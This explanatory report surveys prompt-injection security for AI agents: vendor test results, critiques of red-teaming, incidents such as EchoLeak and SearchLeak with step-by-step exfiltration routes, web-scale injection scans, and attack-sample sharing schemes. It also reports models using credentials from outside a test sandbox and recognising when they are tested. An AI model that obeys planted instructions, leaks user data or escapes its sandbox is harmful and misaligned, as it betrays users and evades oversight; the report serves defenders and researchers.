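Developers publish some of their test results in the system cards of new models. Readers comparing products have to check how each developer obtained its figures. The table gives results from 2026.

| Model and month | Agent's task | Test conditions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Coding | 200 attempts, safeguards off | 0% |
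| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Operating a computer through its screen | 1 attempt, safeguards off | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Operating a computer through its screen | 200 attempts, safeguards off | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Operating a computer through its screen | 200 attempts, safeguards on | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | Browsing | 129 scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | Reading material through tools | OpenAI's trained attacker, average over attempts | 3.77% |

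In the February figures, which VentureBeat took from Anthropic's system card, none of the test attacks succeeded when the model wrote code, but some did when it operated a screen. One overall score would therefore be misleading. Anthropic's additional safeguards helped, but a persistent attacker still succeeded more often than not.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports the Opus 5 result. If the 129 browser scenarios were independent, the rule of three would put the upper bound on successful attacks at about 2.3% of similar scenarios. That is a strong result, but the attacks used matter as much as the number of scenarios. Anthropic had earlier tested its browser extension with an adaptive attacker that combines techniques already known to work. Such an attacker can find new combinations but may miss techniques it has not been given.

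An old test can also become too easy. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that no attack in the evaluation the company first built for the browser pilot succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, even with the product's probes and classifiers switched off. The result shows that the models have improved since the pilot, when attacks still worked. It cannot show whether the probes and classifiers add any protection, because the models resisted every attack without them.

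Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. But when Anthropic tested the model as an agent without its production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused the smallest share of malicious requests of the models compared and was the most willing to help with legitimate security work. A model can therefore become better at resisting prompt injection while becoming more willing to help malicious users.

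OpenAI has changed its method more than Anthropic has. VentureBeat compared documents from spring 2026 and found that OpenAI had tested GPT-5.5 with known attacks on its connectors, which link the model to outside services, and published a single score. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 covered tool use, coding, computer use and browsing, and gave results for up to 200 attempts on some of these.

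For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used GPT-Red, an attacking model it trained through self-play, in which models improve by competing against each other. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-Red's direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 0.05% of the time. Its indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna.

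In OpenAI's tests, Luna was slightly safer than Sol, but on the Gray Swan benchmark, attacks succeeded more than twice as often against Luna. The results do not contradict each other, because the tests used different attacks and counted results differently. Still, a buyer who saw only one set of figures would probably choose the wrong model for some uses. Neither set is independent, since OpenAI tested its own models with its own attacker and the Gray Swan figures came from Anthropic, a competitor.

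Google published no injection results in its documents for Gemini 3.x, according to VentureBeat's comparison. This is less detail than Shi and colleagues gave for Gemini 2.5. The agent-swarm figures for Gemini 4 Argon came later, in a research paper.

Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which is a newer difficulty for testers. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in which Anthropic put a model in a deliberately weak sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it. Most of the tasks were impossible without escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. But Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which share an underlying model, more often said they suspected a test than other recent Claude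 models did. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

OpenAI revised its GPT-6 Astra system card in September 2026 to make a similar point. OpenAI wrote that observing no failures does not establish reliability, and that readers should also consider the evidence that the model recognises when it is being tested.

### The charge of "security theater"

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, argued that developers and governments come close to security theater (measures that reassure people without making them much safer) when they present red-teaming as the answer to every AI risk. A US executive order of the time mentioned red-teaming eight times, but its definition did not specify which risks to test, who should test them or what should happen to the results.

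Feffer and colleagues examined six exercises, including tests of GPT-4, Bing Chat and early Claude models, and surveyed 104 research papers. Many of the exercises had goals as broad as finding "harmful" behaviour. In some, testers had 30 to 50 minutes for each task and kept returning to subjects where they could get a bad answer quickly. Risks that took more effort to expose might go untested.

Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and no exercise's full cost was disclosed. Every exercise found problems, but none led the developer to withhold the model. Developers may have fixed the problems instead, but they often gave too little detail for readers to judge. Feffer and colleagues point out that conflicting interests may keep a company's own team from ever recommending that a release be stopped, while outsiders who might recommend it usually have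 no power to enforce it.

The study relied on public information, and its authors accept that companies may do better work in private. They also found that in every case, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests had missed. Their objection is therefore to treating a red-team exercise as proof of safety, and the failures that red teams find are still real.

To improve matters, they published a list of questions for testers, covering which version of the system the team attacked, which safeguards were on, what resources the attackers had, what counted as success, who would see the results and who was responsible for repairs. The Gemini report covers most of these points and includes a 94.6% success rate for attacks against Google's own new model, which suggests that the company wanted to do more than reassure readers. OpenAI's account of Atlas explains the method well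 but gives no measure of success. NVIDIA's account is specific about faults and repairs but leaves out how many agents the team tested.

Publishing methods also lets other people look for mistakes. Bhagwatkar and colleagues could find and repair AgentDojo's faulty tests because its code is public. People outside OpenAI can't do this for GPT-Red with only a list of success rates.

Outside testers provide a different check because they can disagree with the developer. Help Net Security reports that the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. METR also estimated that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly up to 3. The estimate concerned a later internal model, but thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* used it to dispute Anthropic's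 judgement that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed one of its autonomy risk thresholds.

This dispute is about research automation, and a company choosing an email assistant would find outside estimates of how often attacks succeed against finished products more useful. But the dispute does show that critics can use an outside measurement to support their arguments. Anthropic still decided for itself whether the model had crossed the threshold, so outside testing has done more to address developers grading themselves than to address the lack of power that Feffer and colleagues described.

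## Attacks observed outside the laboratory

Developers' tests show how a product handles attacks that the testers chose. Other evidence comes from researchers who break released products, scans of the public web, and security firms' records of attacks on real organisations. These sources show different things, though news reports often treat them as the same. Researchers may find a serious flaw that no criminal has used, and scans can turn up web pages containing injections that no assistant has followed.

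### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security's Aim Labs built a working attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's email, files and chats. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how it worked. An outsider sends an employee one email. When the employee later asks Copilot a work question, Copilot retrieves that email along with internal documents. It then leaks the most sensitive material in its context to the attacker's server, without the employee clicking anything.

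Microsoft had several layers of defence. A detector screened incoming text for injections, and ordinary code removed outside links from Copilot's answers. A content security policy, which limits where the browser can load material from, blocked images from unknown sites. Copilot also usually cited its sources, which could have led the employee to the strange email.

The researchers got past all of these defences. They worded the email as instructions to its human recipient and never mentioned an AI, so the detector let it through. The code that removed links missed a less common way of writing them. The same gap let Copilot include an image in its answer, which the browser would automatically request from an address containing the stolen data. The browser's policy would have blocked the attacker's own site, but it allowed a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address. The researchers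 also wrote in the email that the recipient should never refer to it, and Copilot did not list it as a source.

Most of these faults were minor on their own. An undetected injection can't steal anything if no data can leave, and the Teams service was harmless until an attacker could make a model put secrets into a URL. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, also blame the design, which put outsiders' emails and internal documents into the same prompt. An information-flow rule like those in FIDES might have stopped the theft however the email was worded, if the rule treated loading an image as sending data.

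Aim Labs reported the attack privately to Microsoft, which began fixing the flaw in the spring and finished the fix on its own servers in May. Both companies published details in June. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

Microsoft reported no known exploitation of EchoLeak against customers. Reddy and Gujral call it the first real-world exploit of its kind, but "real-world" here refers to the product attacked. The only known thefts were demonstrations by Aim's researchers. Aim has a commercial interest because it sells protection against this type of attack, but Microsoft's repair and severity rating confirm that the flaw was serious.

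### SearchLeak, one year later

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a similar attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise. Copilot's search page accepted a query in a web address and followed it as an instruction. An attacker could send an employee a link to a genuine Microsoft page, and one click would make Copilot search the employee's mailbox. Copilot would then put what it found, such as an email title containing a login code, into the address of an image.

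Microsoft had a defence that turned images in Copilot's answers into harmless text, but it ran only after Copilot had finished writing. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it had already requested the image by then. The browser's policy allowed requests to Bing, and Bing's image search passed the request on to the attacker's server. According to Varonis, the attack needed all three weaknesses.

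The attacker's text reached Copilot as if the employee had typed it, so a detector that screens incoming documents would have had nothing to check, and training the model to distrust email would not have helped. To get data out, this attack, like EchoLeak, used a Microsoft service that the browser was allowed to contact. Bing was already on the list of permitted sites that Ravia published in 2025. Microsoft had evidently not closed every similar route after fixing EchoLeak.

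Microsoft has also fixed SearchLeak and says there is no evidence of malicious use, The Next Web reports. However, the OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, describes the attack as "directly causing harm". According to the monitor's disclaimer, its entries are not the OECD's official views. Still, an incident count based on such entries would include SearchLeak as a theft, although no theft is known to have occurred.

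Security firms can also overstate what they demonstrated. The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* describes how the firm Codewall used an SQL injection to get into a database behind McKinsey's AI platform. Codewall said 46.5 million chat messages were accessible. The analyst Edward Kiledjian thought the flaw was probably serious, but that Codewall had not clearly distinguished between having access to data and taking it. Codewall sells automated security testing, so it had an obvious interest in a dramatic account.

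### Injections on the public web

In April 2026, Google published a study of what attackers are trying to do, based on a search of Common Crawl, a public archive that adds 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. Google first looked for familiar phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. Most matches were harmless, because security articles and research papers quote the same phrases. Google therefore used its Gemini model to assess the intent of each suspicious passage and whether it fitted the rest of the page, and people reviewed the results.

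Google found pranks, such as hidden instructions for an assistant to tweet like a bird, and requests to add useful context to summaries. Some businesses tried to make assistants recommend them over competitors. Other site owners tried to keep AI agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finished loading. A small number of injections were designed to steal data, and others to make the agent delete all the files on the user's machine.

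The attacks were mostly crude. Google's example of attempted data theft was a website owner's experiment, and Google considered the file-deletion command unlikely to work. It saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

Google also repeated the scan on several versions of the archive and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It published no counts, so the rise could be a few dozen new injections or many thousands. It also did not say whether it counted pages or sites, which matters because one site owner can add the same text to hundreds of pages. The rise is some evidence of growing interest, but a poor basis for predicting how fast attacks will increase.

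Google did not say what share of the injections were pranks or search manipulation either. The best available figures come from Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl's October 2025 archive for 3,963 phrases, and added results from two search engines that index internet-connected servers. After removing tutorials and other false matches, they had 15,387 injections. The table shows the aims of these injections. The percentages add up to more than 100 because some injections had several.

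| Apparent aim | Injections | Share | Sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 58% | 1,864 |
| Stop it from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 27% | 1,795 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 20% | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 17% | 121 |
| Promote a product, source, person or review | 1,521 | 10% | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 0.1% | 10 |

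Search manipulation and similar promotion made up about a tenth of the total. Pranks are not counted separately, but many would fall under disruption, which includes requests for random numbers. Much of the disruption also seems to come from site owners who want to interfere with programs that copy their pages. In the Common Crawl data, the site's own operator wrote about 81% of the injections.

Injections were also rare and repetitive. Khodayari and colleagues found them on 9,676 of the Common Crawl pages, about one in 124,000. Fifty-four templates accounted for 95% of the whole collection.

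To test whether the injections worked, 13 models were asked to summarise pages containing 100 of them, with each page supplied in four formats. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or about 1.6%. Small models given plain text followed the injections most often, at 8%, probably because that format removes the signs that a passage was hidden from human readers. Some of the low rates for other formats are misleading because the page was too long for the model to process. The models had no tools, so the test does not show how often an agent would have taken a harmful action.

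Web injections can have more serious aims. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports findings by the security company Forcepoint, which include a page with complete instructions for a PayPal payment, written for agents that can spend money. Neither Forcepoint nor Google found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tools. The copying that Khodayari and colleagues found is consistent with such tools, but it could also come from people copying each other's pranks.

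### Counts of attacked organisations

The most quoted figure for attacks on real organisations comes from the security company CrowdStrike, whose *2026 Global Threat Report* counted more than 90 organisations where attackers injected malicious prompts into legitimate AI tools (CrowdStrike, 2026). The prompts made the tools generate commands for stealing credentials and, according to ITPro's *CrowdStrike says AI is officially supercharging cyber attacks*, cryptocurrency.

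CrowdStrike's figure is evidence of real attacks, but it isn't a count of assistants hijacked by email. CrowdStrike's description would also fit an intruder who already controls an employee's computer and uses the AI tool on it to write commands. In that case, the company would need to keep intruders off the computer, and a detector for malicious email would do little to help. The figure also isn't a rate. Calculating one would require knowing how many organisations CrowdStrike could observe and how many of them used such tools.

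In the same announcement, CrowdStrike reports that "AI-enabled adversaries" increased their operations by 89% in a year, but this figure covers operations by attackers who use AI, whatever their target.

According to the *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (CrowdStrike, 2026), attackers in one campaign sent nearly 200,000 requests to AI models in two minutes, and a group linked to North Korea put a malicious software package into 131 AI frameworks. Neither attack, as described, is a prompt injection. The report also found that alerts triggered by AI agents grew 2.5 times as fast as those triggered by people. These alerts are leads for analysts to investigate, and an agent doing legitimate work in an unusual way could presumably set one off.

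CrowdStrike sells products that detect attacks, so it benefits when customers think attacks are common. It also sees intrusions that academic researchers cannot. Its count is therefore worth taking seriously as evidence that attackers target AI tools, but a company can't use it to estimate how likely its own assistant is to be attacked.

### What logs miss

Security logs contain only what a person or program noticed. An attack that makes an assistant print random numbers is obvious to the user, but in EchoLeak the employee would have seen at most a broken image, and the answer would not have cited the malicious email.

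The stolen data may not pass through any system the victim can monitor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, an attack that researchers demonstrated on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when it was connected to a user's Gmail. A malicious email made the agent find private data in the inbox and send it out by visiting a web address. The agent ran on the provider's servers, so the request might not appear in the user's browser or their company's logs.

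TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that researchers at Salt Labs hid code in an email to the AI agent Manus. Manus flagged their simpler attempts to its owner, but when they disguised the code in an unusual format, it sent a warning only after running the code. The developer has since fixed the flaw.

A log can understate the share of well-hidden attacks because they are harder to notice. Suppose a company receives 1,000 crude attacks and 20 well-hidden ones, and notices 90% of the crude attacks but only 5% of the hidden ones. Its log will contain 900 crude attacks and one hidden attack, so hidden attacks will make up only 0.1% of the log, compared with about 2% of the real total. If half the hidden attacks succeed and none of the crude ones do, the company will know of at most one of the ten successful attacks. A better detector would also make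 the log grow faster, even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

Web scans have a similar bias because they search for known phrases. They would probably miss an email like EchoLeak's, which never mentioned AI, even if someone posted it on a public page. Common Crawl also excludes private mailboxes and most social media. Khodayari and colleagues add that a malicious site could show its injection only to AI agents and give ordinary crawlers a harmless page. They therefore describe their count as a lower bound.

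Unlike records of known attacks, tests that look for the worst case tend to overstate the risk. Nasr and colleagues' search program beat most of the defences it attacked, but this does not show that anyone outside the laboratory was trying to. Companies still need such tests because a serious flaw may have no known victims, as with EchoLeak, which let an attacker steal confidential data from Copilot with a single email until Microsoft fixed it.

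Google suggests, plausibly, that criminals have been slow to use these attacks because injection used to be difficult and hijacked AI systems often couldn't carry out a malicious task reliably. It expects this to change as agents become more capable and attackers automate their work. If so, a low number of past attacks is weak evidence that next year's number will be low, especially for a company that has just given its assistant new tools.

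Field data is better than worst-case tests for deciding which common attacks a detector should block and what a company should monitor. The decision to let an assistant read both strangers' emails and a confidential budget should depend more on worst-case tests, because one unnoticed theft could cause serious harm.

### From an observed attack to a repeatable test

Attacks seen in use can be added to later tests. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google does this for products such as Gmail and Docs. Google collects attacks from its own red teams, outside researchers who receive rewards, and public disclosures. Staff reproduce each attack, check whether they already have it, classify its technique and impact, and assign someone to deal with it.

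A program then generates variants of the attack, which the team splits into training and validation sets. Google measures a change to a defence by simulating attacks on its products with the defence on and off, using the same test files each time. The team can update simple rules, such as blocking a particular text pattern, immediately while it retrains slower defences. Gavish says that attack success rates have fallen but gives no figures, so the account is more useful as a description of the method than as evidence that the products are safe.

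A team could turn EchoLeak into a test for the email assistant in much the same way. The team would reuse the budget with the planted figure, replace the attacker's server with its own, and save the mailbox, the user's question, the system prompt and the model version. As in LLMail-Inject, it should log each stage separately, ending with whether the figure appeared in an image address and whether it reached the team's server.

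The team should run the attack several times on each version of the assistant, starting with the one that had the flaw. If the attack fails on that version, the test has not reproduced the original problem, and a pass on the repaired version means little. To check the code that removes links, the team can again replace the model with a script, this time one that always writes the dangerous address.

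The variants should cover different wordings of the email, other ways of writing a link, and every permitted service that can fetch an outside address. Testers who tried this on Copilot after learning of the route through Teams might have found the one through Bing before Varonis did. The test should fail if the planted figure reaches the team's server by any route.

If the team splits the variants of EchoLeak at random, the validation set will contain close copies of the training emails. The team can avoid this by holding back every variant of some attacks, but that requires a collection of different attacks, and Ravia notes that good collections of real injections are scarce.

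## Sharing attack samples between organisations

A team that needs more varied attacks can write them itself, hire testers, or get attack samples from organisations that have already faced such attacks. An attack sample is a record of an attack, the context in which someone tried it, and the result.

In a commentary for SC Media, the co-founders of AIUC, a company that insures AI agents, argue that organisations should share attack samples. Companies build agents on similar models and connect them to similar systems, so an incident at one can affect many others. No company can learn about every failure from its own agents. If companies keep their incidents to themselves, attackers can keep exploiting a weakness that someone has already found.

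Suppose an email that posed as part of the user's task caused another company's assistant to send a contract to an outsider. The team defending the budget could use that email as a test, add it to its detector's training examples, or train its model to ignore it. The email might well work on the team's assistant too, since attacks that broke the most resistant model in Gray Swan's arena often broke the others. But attacks on weak models mostly failed on strong ones, so the email could also be useless.

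### What a useful record holds

The text of an attack is rarely enough to reproduce it. A malicious email, for example, may have worked only because the user had just asked about contracts, or because the assistant had a tool for sending files. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes scenarios that each store the conversation up to the attack, with a marked gap for the attacker's text. Anyone who has the scenario can rerun the original attack or put a new one in the gap.

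The table shows what a record of the contract theft might contain. All the details are invented.

| Part of the record | Example | Why the recipient needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The whole email, including hidden formatting | To rerun the attack and write variants |
| Context | System prompt, user's request, earlier messages, available tools, where the email appeared | To rebuild the situation |
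| Target | Model version, settings and date | To judge whether the attack is out of date |
| Defences on | Detector version and threshold; no limit on recipients | To know which defences the attack got past |
| Result | Detector missed the email in 20 of 20 runs; contract left the company in 7 | To compare with their own result |
| Technique | Presents the theft as an unfinished step of the user's task | To tell whether the attack is new to them |

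Test results for a shared sample should cover several runs. When Dziemian and colleagues reran winning attacks on the Claude and GPT models those attacks had originally broken, at least half worked again, which was among the higher rates in the study. A recipient therefore learns little about whether a sample works from one failed attempt.

The AIUC co-founders point out that some evidence can disappear when an agent reads an injection on somebody else's web page, because the page may change before investigators look at it. They recommend saving a copy of everything the agent read, along with its tool calls and output. They would also record whether earlier testing or monitoring had flagged the behaviour and how people responded. This helps other companies because fixing a failure to act on a warning is different from fixing a failure to detect the problem.

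Failed attacks are worth recording too. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, expects near misses to be the most valuable thing to share because, unlike breaches, they don't make the news.

The technique is harder to record than the rest because identifying it requires judgement. Two emails with hardly a word in common may use the same technique, and a single email may combine several.

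### A larger collection that trained a weaker agent

The size of a collection can mislead its users if it contains thousands of attacks but only a few techniques. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested in *PIPETTE* whether the program that finds the most working attacks also provides the best training data.

They began with two published programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, which use reinforcement learning to train an attacking model, as OpenAI does for Atlas. They ran both against two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-8B, on 560 practice cases that each paired a user's task with an attacker's goal. They kept every injection that worked and used each set to retrain the model it had worked against.

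They retrained the models in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to take the same actions with an injection present as it took without one. In reinforcement learning, the model chooses its own actions and is rewarded if it completes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's.

The retrained models were then tested on 40 AgentDojo cases with three kinds of attack not used in training. One was a fixed attack that imitates the markers separating the parts of a chat. The other two were adaptive search programs, including the one Nasr and colleagues used, that made about 250 attempts per case. The table gives the number of cases in which the most successful of the three attacks hijacked the agent. Its last column is for PIPETTE, the attack program by He and colleagues.

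| Retrained model | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| *Attacks collected on Qwen3-4B* | 4,282 | 7,132 | 8,299 |
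| *Attacks collected on Llama-8B* | 1,671 | 1,783 | 2,112 |

On Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded in 68.75% of the practice cases and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded in 33.39% and collected 4,282. But after reinforcement learning, the model trained on PISmith's collection did worse in testing. Attacks succeeded against it in 19 of the 40 test cases, compared with 11 for the model trained on RL-Hammer's collection.

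PISmith's collection also gave the worse result in two of the other three setups, but only by one or two cases. On Llama-8B, the two collections were nearly the same size, so we can learn little from those comparisons about whether a bigger collection helps. Even the gap between 19 and 11 is weak evidence. If the two models were equally vulnerable and the results were independent, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

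The 40 cases were also unusually hard because He and colleagues chose ones in which simple attacks had hijacked Qwen3-4B before any retraining. The figures therefore come from a stress test and don't estimate how often attacks would succeed across AgentDojo.

PIPETTE's collection was the largest on both models and produced the fewest hijacked cases in all four setups, so a large collection isn't harmful in itself. The problem with PISmith's collection is more likely its contents.

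### Rewarding new techniques

He and colleagues suspect that PISmith and RL-Hammer kept reusing a few techniques. Rewarding a program for each success does little to push it beyond the first trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished. Both programs are also trained to vary their attacks, but the training measures variety by differences in wording or by how unpredictable the text is. RL-Hammer's designers reported that it earned its variety reward by changing capitalisation or adding irrelevant text.

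PIPETTE measures variety by technique. A small language model reads each successful injection and describes how the text redirects the agent, leaving out details such as account numbers. Another program turns each description into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that similar descriptions have similar vectors. PIPETTE then looks for 32 basic techniques that can be combined to reproduce all the descriptions, by minimising

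½‖X − DΓ‖² + α‖Γ‖₁.

X contains the descriptions, D contains the basic techniques, and Γ records how much of each technique goes into each description. The first term grows when the techniques reproduce the descriptions poorly. The second grows when a description combines many techniques, and α sets the weight of this second term.

When a new injection arrives, PIPETTE finds the known techniques that come closest to it. A language model then grades how completely they explain the injection, which gives a score E between 0 (not at all) and 1 (completely). The attack program earns an extra reward of

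s(1 − E),

where s is 1 if the injection hijacked the agent and 0 if it failed. A working injection that known techniques explain completely earns nothing extra. One with E = 0.25 earns 0.75. A failed injection also earns nothing, however original it is, so the program can't raise its reward by writing nonsense. PIPETTE rebuilds its list of techniques every 25 training steps, and a trick that was new at one point soon stops earning the extra reward.

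He and colleagues used the same score to check the repetition theory. They measured how well the techniques found in each collection explained the chat-marker attacks, which none of the three programs had seen. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stopped improving early in training. PIPETTE's reached about 0.60.

This supports the theory, though PIPETTE had an advantage because its reward used the same kind of score. Nobody has checked the grading model against human judgement. The number of hijacked cases is better evidence, but the collections also differed in size and in how the programs sampled their attacks. He and colleagues accept that narrow coverage may not be the only cause of the gap.

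### How the recipient uses the samples

The choice of retraining method mattered at least as much as the choice of collection. With PISmith's attacks, Qwen3-4B was compromised in 19 cases after reinforcement learning but only 5 after supervised fine-tuning. However, fine-tuning reduced the share of ordinary tasks the model completed from 61.86% to 53.61%, while reinforcement learning left it at 60.82%. Llama-8B's completion rate fell much further, from 40.21% to about 16% after fine-tuning on either program's attacks, so some of its apparent security may have come from giving up on tasks.

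PIPETTE's second stage is meant to avoid this. It teaches the agent to look for instructions in whatever it has just read, and to check that each planned action serves the user's request. A single reward for the whole task could not show the agent where it went wrong, so during training the program also compares how likely each word of the agent's output would be if it had been told to ignore the injection and if it had been told to obey it. The program then encourages the words that fit the first instruction.

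After this training, Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of its ordinary tasks, slightly more than the original model. Fixed AgentDojo attacks worked on the two small models less than 0.5% of the time on average. The adaptive searches succeeded more often. On the larger gpt-oss-20b, the stronger search hijacked the agent in 4 of the 40 hard cases, down from 37 before retraining.

Those adaptive attackers ran on a model with only 4 billion parameters and were not told how PIPETTE works. Kurakin and colleagues showed how safe a model can look when only weak attackers test it, so a better attacker may succeed in well over four cases in 40.

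PIPETTE does not directly test sharing between organisations. One team collected all the attacks, taking each set from the model it later retrained. A company that receives samples will often have a different model, and some of the attacks will not work on it. The practice and test cases came from different benchmarks, which is a little like using samples from another company's product. However, the two benchmarks share many tools and some of the attacker's goals.

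The study still gives a reason not to value a shared collection by its size alone. If ten companies run the same attack program and pool the results, they may have ten times as many samples but hardly any more techniques. Companies whose testers think differently from one another could gain much more from pooling, as the crowd did in Nasr and colleagues' contest.

Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* similarly suggests that buyers ask vendors how many distinct techniques they tested, how the agent fared against an attacker with hundreds of attempts, and how often the hardened agent still finished its job. A company that shares an attack email could help answer the last question by including a copy without the injection, so that recipients can check that their assistant still reads it properly.

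### Open and restricted release

Some contest organisers publish every submission, including failed attacks, as Microsoft did with LLMail-Inject. Any researcher can then check the organisers' conclusions, and a start-up gets the same data as a large developer. Releasing the LLMail-Inject data carried little risk because the contest used small models and an invented mailbox.

The arena's attacks had broken some of the leading models of the time, and Dziemian and colleagues released them in tiers.

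| Recipient | What they can get |
|---|---|
| Anyone | The test software without its attack texts, and 95 attacks on a Qwen model |
| Anyone who asks | A test of their model against the full benchmark of 2,679 attacks |
| Developers who took part | All the attacks on their own models and on open-weight models |
| The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI | All the data |

The organisers published the 95 attacks because none had worked on any closed model, meaning one that users can reach only through its developer's service. This makes the attacks less useful to both attackers and defenders. A company whose email assistant runs on a closed model can learn from them how injections are written, but it already has reason to expect them to fail on its product.

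The attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5, by contrast, carried over so well to other models that they would be useful to almost any defender or criminal. Under the tiers, Anthropic receives them but competing developers do not, even though many would work on the competitors' models. The two government institutes hold the whole set and could presumably warn the other developers.

The offer to test a model on request is a sensible compromise. A small company can learn how vulnerable its model is without receiving thousands of working attacks. But it can't train a detector on a test score, and it has to trust the organiser to run the test properly.

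### Channels for sharing

Security companies have exchanged information about ordinary cyberattacks for years. *As the Frontier Scales, Shared Intelligence Matters More* (Brown, 2026) describes how this works in the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose members include Brown's employer, Trinity Cyber. Each week the company contributes several thousand indicators of compromise, which are traces of an attack such as the address of a criminal's server or the fingerprint of a malicious file. Members can also share research with each other before publishing it, which gives the others time to prepare.

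Indicators work well for servers and files because every victim can search for the same address or fingerprint, but they would work badly for prompt injections, which are easy to reword. Brown's account doesn't mention prompt injections among the things members exchange. The early research is a closer model for LLM applications because it describes how an attack works.

The most ambitious AI-specific proposal is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 technology organisations led by NVIDIA, announced it on 4 August 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the draft calls for confidential reports of incidents and near misses, quick warnings to affected organisations, and joint analysis that doesn't assign blame. SAFE might also publish reusable tests and detection rules. Independent governors would run it so no single vendor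 controlled the findings.

SAFE covers much more than prompt injection, and attack samples would be only one part of what it collects. Its backers proposed it after OpenAI and Anthropic models attacked real organisations during tests, which happened without any prompt injection.

In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or AI-ISAC. Companies, usually in one industry, use an ISAC to warn each other about attacks. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director were meant to set it up. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reports that in February 2026 an official at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, described the project as an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date. The AI-ISAC appears not to have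 launched since.

AI-ISAC's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025) announced a different organisation with the same name, which monitors threats from cyberattacks to climate and space. It appears unconnected to the federal plan, so a company invited to join "the AI-ISAC" should check which one sent the invitation.

IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's ISAC, doubts that a new body is the best approach and argues in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* for using existing centres. IT-ISAC has an obvious interest in this, but its members already know and trust each other, and a new body would need years to build that trust. A bank's existing ISAC may also know more about how a hijacked payment agent would do damage. The drawback is that samples could be scattered across a dozen industries even though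 the attacks exploit the same few models.

MITRE, the non-profit that maintains the ATLAS threat catalogue, and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, each run a narrower scheme. The table compares the channels as of late 2026.

| Channel | Who takes part | What they exchange | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Open to the wider industry under the draft | AI incidents, near misses and possibly tests | Proposed in August 2026 |
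| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | Anyone can submit; contributors can apply to see the data | Anonymised incident reports | Launched in October 2024 |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities | Members announced an agreement in March 2025 |
| Federal AI-ISAC | Government and industry | Information about threats to AI security | Planned in 2025; no known launch |
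| Cyber Threat Alliance | Member security companies | Indicators and early research, mostly on ordinary cyberattacks | Operating |

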